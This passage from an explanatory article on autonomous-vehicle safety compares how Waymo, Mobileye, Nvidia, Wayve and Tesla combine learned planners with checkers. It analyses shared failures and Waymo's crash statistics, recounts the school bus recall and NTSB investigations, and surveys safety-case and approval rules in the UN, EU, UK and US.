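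It also matters which part takes over in difficult situations. Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that drives by PDM-Closed until all 15 of its trajectories score zero, then hands control to a network trained by self-play. Against standard traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenes, the hybrid scored 57, compared with 24 for PDM-Closed and 45 for the network alone. This is a good way to raise performance, but it leaves the most difficult situations to the network, which nobody can inspect. The program tests the network's preferred actions before using them, but only for one second ahead and on the same assumption of constant velocity. A Simplex design would instead give control to the proven component in those situations.

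## How cars on the road combine these methods

Companies that run or sell self-driving cars use more than one of the three remedies. Most let neural networks drive, keep some quantities readable, supply maps and physical limits, and add a separate check on each trajectory. They disagree about how much of this a safe car needs.

### Waymo's driver and its validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a driver built from three networks. The first combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and outputs the objects around the car. The second, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane past it may be clear, but this network can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. The third network, the World Decoder, uses both outputs to predict what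 other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory.

Engineers can train the three networks together because they pass each other embeddings rather than finished lists of objects. The model also outputs readable descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo uses for simulation and for checking the driver. The World Decoder also receives the embeddings, so these descriptions are not a bottleneck like the concept layer in CW-Net, and a cyclist on the object list may have had no influence on the trajectory.

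Waymo's separate validation layer, which tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, serves as the checker would in a Simplex design. The Simplex proof, however, needs a checker that engineers can verify. Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. These methods may help the layer judge situations that a short list of rules would get wrong, but they may also make part of it as hard to verify as the planner. Waymo's posts contain no proof that the layer rejects every dangerous trajectory.

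### Mobileye, Nvidia and GM

Mobileye calls its design a compound AI system, meaning several networks and hand-written components with separate jobs. One subsystem perceives the road with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also needed a way to combine subsystems when the output is not a yes or no, since a majority vote cannot choose among three different trajectories. In Mobileye's design, a primary component proposes an output and a guardian accepts or rejects it. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the output of a fallback component.

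The combined output can be wrong in only three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong.
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it by mistake, and the fallback is wrong.

Each of these failures requires two errors at once, as in a majority vote. Mobileye's fallback only has to be right most of the time, unlike the fallback in a Simplex proof, so the design achieves a low failure rate but does not prove that failures cannot happen.

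Nvidia's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as the company described it in January 2026, runs two complete driving systems in parallel. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, alongside a classical stack with conventional modules and explicit rules. An evaluator gives control to the classical stack when it judges that the network can't handle the situation with confidence. In the hybrid that Distelzweig and colleagues built, the network instead took over when the rules failed. The safety of Nvidia's design depends heavily on the evaluator, because a network can be confident when it is wrong. A human driver also has to supervise the CLA, so the classical stack is not the last safeguard.

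General Motors also favours several components over a single network. It plans to offer motorway driving that needs no supervision in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, using lidar, radar and cameras.

### Wayve and Tesla

*Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, 2021) takes the opposite view. It argues that a car should learn the whole driving task, and it rejects the idea that learning faces a special safety barrier. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because every design above already depends on networks to find pedestrians, and nobody can prove that those networks find all of them. If a safety case has to rest on statistical evidence about perception, the same sort of evidence might be enough for planning. The counterargument is that a checker can still rule out some planning errors for certain, and it makes little sense to give that up because perception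 errors remain.

According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and the truck company Waabi are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Tesla uses only cameras. Wayve sells its software to carmakers, and Nissan plans to use it in driver-assistance systems from its 2027 financial year.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its service. He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot undo a mistake by trying again. Waymo has published no results from these trials, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start. Neither Wayve nor Tesla has a driverless record comparable in size to Waymo's.

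### Shared failures

Shared failures weaken the combination of planner and checker just as they weaken redundant perception. Suppose a planner and a checker each fail once in 10,000 hours, so p = 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability p² = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that a share s of each component's failures have a common cause, such as fog or a type of vehicle missing from both sets of training data. The joint rate becomes

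s·p + ((1 − s)·p)²

If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so both fail together about once in 100,000 hours.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |
| All | 10,000 hours |

If just one in 10,000 failures is shared between components, the benefit of combining them is halved. If 10% are shared, removing all the other failures would hardly change the result, and adding a third component with the same weakness would not change it. Engineers therefore gain more by finding the causes of shared failures than by improving each component separately.

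Measuring the joint rate directly would take an impractical number of hours, but engineers can calculate it by multiplying the planner's failure rate by the share of those failures that the checker misses. To estimate that share, they can collect situations, on the road or in simulation, in which the planner proposed a dangerous trajectory, and run the checker on each. If it catches 300 out of 300, the 3/n rule puts the share it misses below 1% with 95% confidence, and the joint rate below one in a million hours. To support the figure of one in 100 million, the checker would have to catch 30,000 out of 30,000. The bound assumes that the collected failures resemble future ones.

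### Waymo's checker and the model it checks

Waymo says the World Decoder generates the trajectories and also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, it can miss the model's errors in interpreting the scene. For example, if the model mistakes a school bus with flashing lights for an ordinary parked bus and generates a trajectory past it, the validation layer would not detect the traffic violation. The layer could still catch errors made later, such as a path that comes too close to a cyclist whom the model has located correctly.

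Waymo might also feed the layer from sources other than the model. Its lidar and radar could confirm without the model that a path is free of solid objects, though neither can read a stop sign. In its posts, Waymo describes the layer as independent and separate, but does not specify which of the layer's inputs come from outside the model.

Waymo uses a simulator to create rare situations and an automated critic to flag bad driving. It says that without a critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo adapts all three from one foundation model, so a distinction that model hasn't learned, such as between a bus that is loading and one that is parked, could be missing from all of them. Police, school districts and cameras on buses don't depend on the model, and they turned out to be important checks.

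### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it published. The intervals use the exact Poisson formula and treat the human figure as exactly known, so they are somewhat too narrow.

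| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected for humans | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that American operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most.

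The largest adjustment is for unreported injuries. Officials estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes nationally, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68. The estimate may not be accurate for each city. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries do not include this adjustment.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers varies a good deal between cities, mostly because the human crash rate varies. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 6.71, a 90% reduction. In Los Angeles, it had 0.86 against a benchmark of 2.49, a 65% reduction. The reduction in a new city could fall outside that range.

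Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. In collisions between vehicles at intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where humans would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of all its injury crashes, it had 88 where humans would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and the RSS proofs also leave this case out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all American operators, which requires no mileage figures, and its results for intersections are consistent with Waymo's.

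Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower. Waymo took part in this research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the research is not fully independent, but an insurer has its own reasons to get the figures right.

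### What the record leaves open

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison accounts for this by using human crashes from the same areas, but it does not predict how the cars would perform on a country road or in a snowstorm.

A more serious objection is that most of Waymo's miles came from earlier versions of its software. Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, makes this point in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. In the four cities with the longest record, the fleet drove about 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If a version ran for one month without a death, we could be 95% confident only that its fatality rate was at most 20 per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the human rate. Serious injuries take less driving to assess, because human drivers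 would have about three such crashes in a month's driving. A month without any is just enough to show that a version does better.

Waymo's injury crash rate was 80% below the human rate over its first 7.1 million miles and is 82% below it over 271 million miles. Such a steady average through years of updates is good evidence that the company's release process has kept the overall crash rate low, but much weaker evidence that no update has broken a particular behaviour.

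Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test without a death. But Waymo's results group deaths with serious injuries and cover many versions of its system, so they do not amount to that test.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the lights stop flashing and the arm retracts. On an undivided road, this applies to traffic in both directions. The rule is short and not hard to write in logic.

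In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, it crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left round it and passed the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists a single media report as evidence.

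Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The feature existed before the fault, but after Waymo introduced the new prediction method, the system sometimes concluded, while waiting for a school bus, that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road.

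If this account is right, the software had the rule about school buses, but another goal outranked it, and a change to a learned predictor made that goal apply where it never had before. Waymo's engineers reordered the priorities so that staying stopped for the bus comes first, much as the designers of a rulebook would swap two rules. They found the fault in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

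The Austin school district also listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, in a letter to Waymo written after 18 November. Five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had reassured the district about the update, though some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running. The company declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

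One of the January cases involved a different kind of failure. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

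The new priorities could not help here because the system acted on false information from a person. A human fallback is attractive as a redundant component because it shares no training data with the network, but people watching a remote video feed make their own mistakes. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It later added a case from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

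On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. The number of known incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, but Waymo's cars may have committed violations without being cited, since many buses have no cameras.

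### Disputes about the cause and the comparison

Koopman does not accept Waymo's explanation. He writes that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down, and that those that stopped and then moved on generally did not move in a way that would have cleared the road for the bus. The recall report may describe only one of several faults. Outsiders cannot settle this, because a removal test or a rerun with the old predictor would need the software and sensor logs, which Waymo holds. The public has only Waymo's account, in a case where a faithful explanation would be most useful.

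He also argues that the cars did much worse than people. Austin recorded 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars, or 12%, while he estimates that about 1% of the area's human drivers had one. This comparison overstates the difference because Waymo's cars average perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 miles a month, four or five times as much as a typical private car. Per mile, Waymo's violation rate is two or three times the human rate, rather than twelve times. That is still a poor result for a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

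Human drivers also learned faster than Waymo's cars. An Austin school police official said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a ticket for one car doesn't change how any of them drive until engineers update the fleet. An update that works then fixes the problem in every car at once.

Koopman proposes putting stopped school buses outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the manufacturer claims the car can drive safely. The cars could avoid bus routes at school times, using timetables that school districts already have, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The second option would make a good rule for a checker because recognising a large yellow bus is easier than reading its lights. The checker would therefore rely on more reliable information,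 though cars would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses.

Two later recalls have a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed down when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road but might not stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or because they failed to recognise the zone. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that a car recognises hazards and that it ranks them correctly.

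### Using the methods in a safety case

Waymo decides whether to release software based on a safety case, then uses the crash comparison afterwards as confirmation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address. Neither Waymo's approach nor the standard requires a particular technique, so explanations, checkers and built-in knowledge serve as evidence for individual claims in the case.

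Take the claim that a car does not pass a school bus while its signals are active. Engineers could divide it as follows:

| Smaller claim | Suitable evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | test images in many light conditions | a bus or light pattern missing from the tests |
| The planner stops because of the signals | removal tests, concept values | the tests cover only the scenes tried |
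| The checker rejects any trajectory past the bus | proof about the checker's program | another rule may outrank this one |
| The car can stop in time | braking limits built into the vehicle model | ice, worn tyres |
| A remote assistant answers correctly | measured error rate | distraction, a poor picture |

Even a perfect proof in the third row can add little, because the weakest row limits the whole claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car misreads the signals in one encounter in 1,000. It also asks for help in one encounter in 100, and the assistant answers wrongly one time in 50, which adds one violation in 5,000 encounters. The total is about 1.2 violations per 1,000 encounters, even if the checker never fails. Engineers can do the same calculation with real figures to decide what to work on next, which in this example is perception.

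The second row matters even when a car always stops, as the car in the CW-Net road test did for the cyclist. A planner might stop for school buses only because the traffic around them has stopped, and a removal test can reveal this before the car meets a bus on an empty street. Manufacturers are most tempted to leave this row out, because a car that always stops seems to need no explanation.

Updates are the hardest part in practice. The fault arose from the interaction between Waymo's new predictor, which presumably passed its own tests, and the feature for priority vehicles, which had worked for a long time. A safety case therefore has to record which claims depend on which components, so that engineers recheck the claim about school buses when they change the predictor. Koopman calls the incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. That is too strong for the argument about crashes,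 which still has strong support, but it is a fair description of what happened to the argument that Waymo's process catches regressions before release and repairs them promptly.

### What approval rules ask for

The United Nations sets vehicle regulations that many countries, including those of the EU, the UK and Japan, apply. Its Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and contains a rule that a program could check. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

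v/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in m/s. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car has to cope with any cut-in that leaves it about 1.2 seconds. The approval authority checks this with documents and track tests, and does not require a proof that it holds in every case. The regulation also requires a recorder, which stores events such as a request for the driver to take over but not the reasons for the car's decisions.

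A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies on the safety case. The manufacturer must argue that the system is free of unreasonable risk, show that its organisation can manage safety, and report on how its cars perform after approval. Authorities can audit the argument and test the car. The regulation does not prescribe how the car makes decisions, so an end-to-end network and a compound system can both qualify.

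The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. These also require a safety assessment and an audit, and include a suggested target of at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.09. Demonstrating this rate from driving data alone would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. That is nearly three times Waymo's total mileage, so an applicant has to rely on other evidence.

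The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it largely exempts cars and leaves future vehicle legislation to take these requirements into account. An approval authority can ask a manufacturer how its planner works, but no general rule requires it to refuse a planner whose decisions nobody can explain.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman's criterion uses nearly the same words but applies them to each situation separately. Waymo's cars could comfortably pass a test of average safety and still fail his test at every school bus. The Act also requires a car to drive legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A regulator therefore has to decide how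 often cars may illegally pass school buses, and can accept statistics as evidence.

In the United States, manufacturers traditionally certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after something has gone wrong. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can press for a recall. Some states, such as California, also require permits. In Waymo's case, the company had to describe the defect and its remedy, but did not have to prove that the remedy worked before its cars continued driving around school buses.

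These rules require manufacturers to provide an argument and evidence, but none requires an explainable planner or a mathematical proof of safe driving. A proof or a faithful explanation counts only as far as it supports a claim in that argument.
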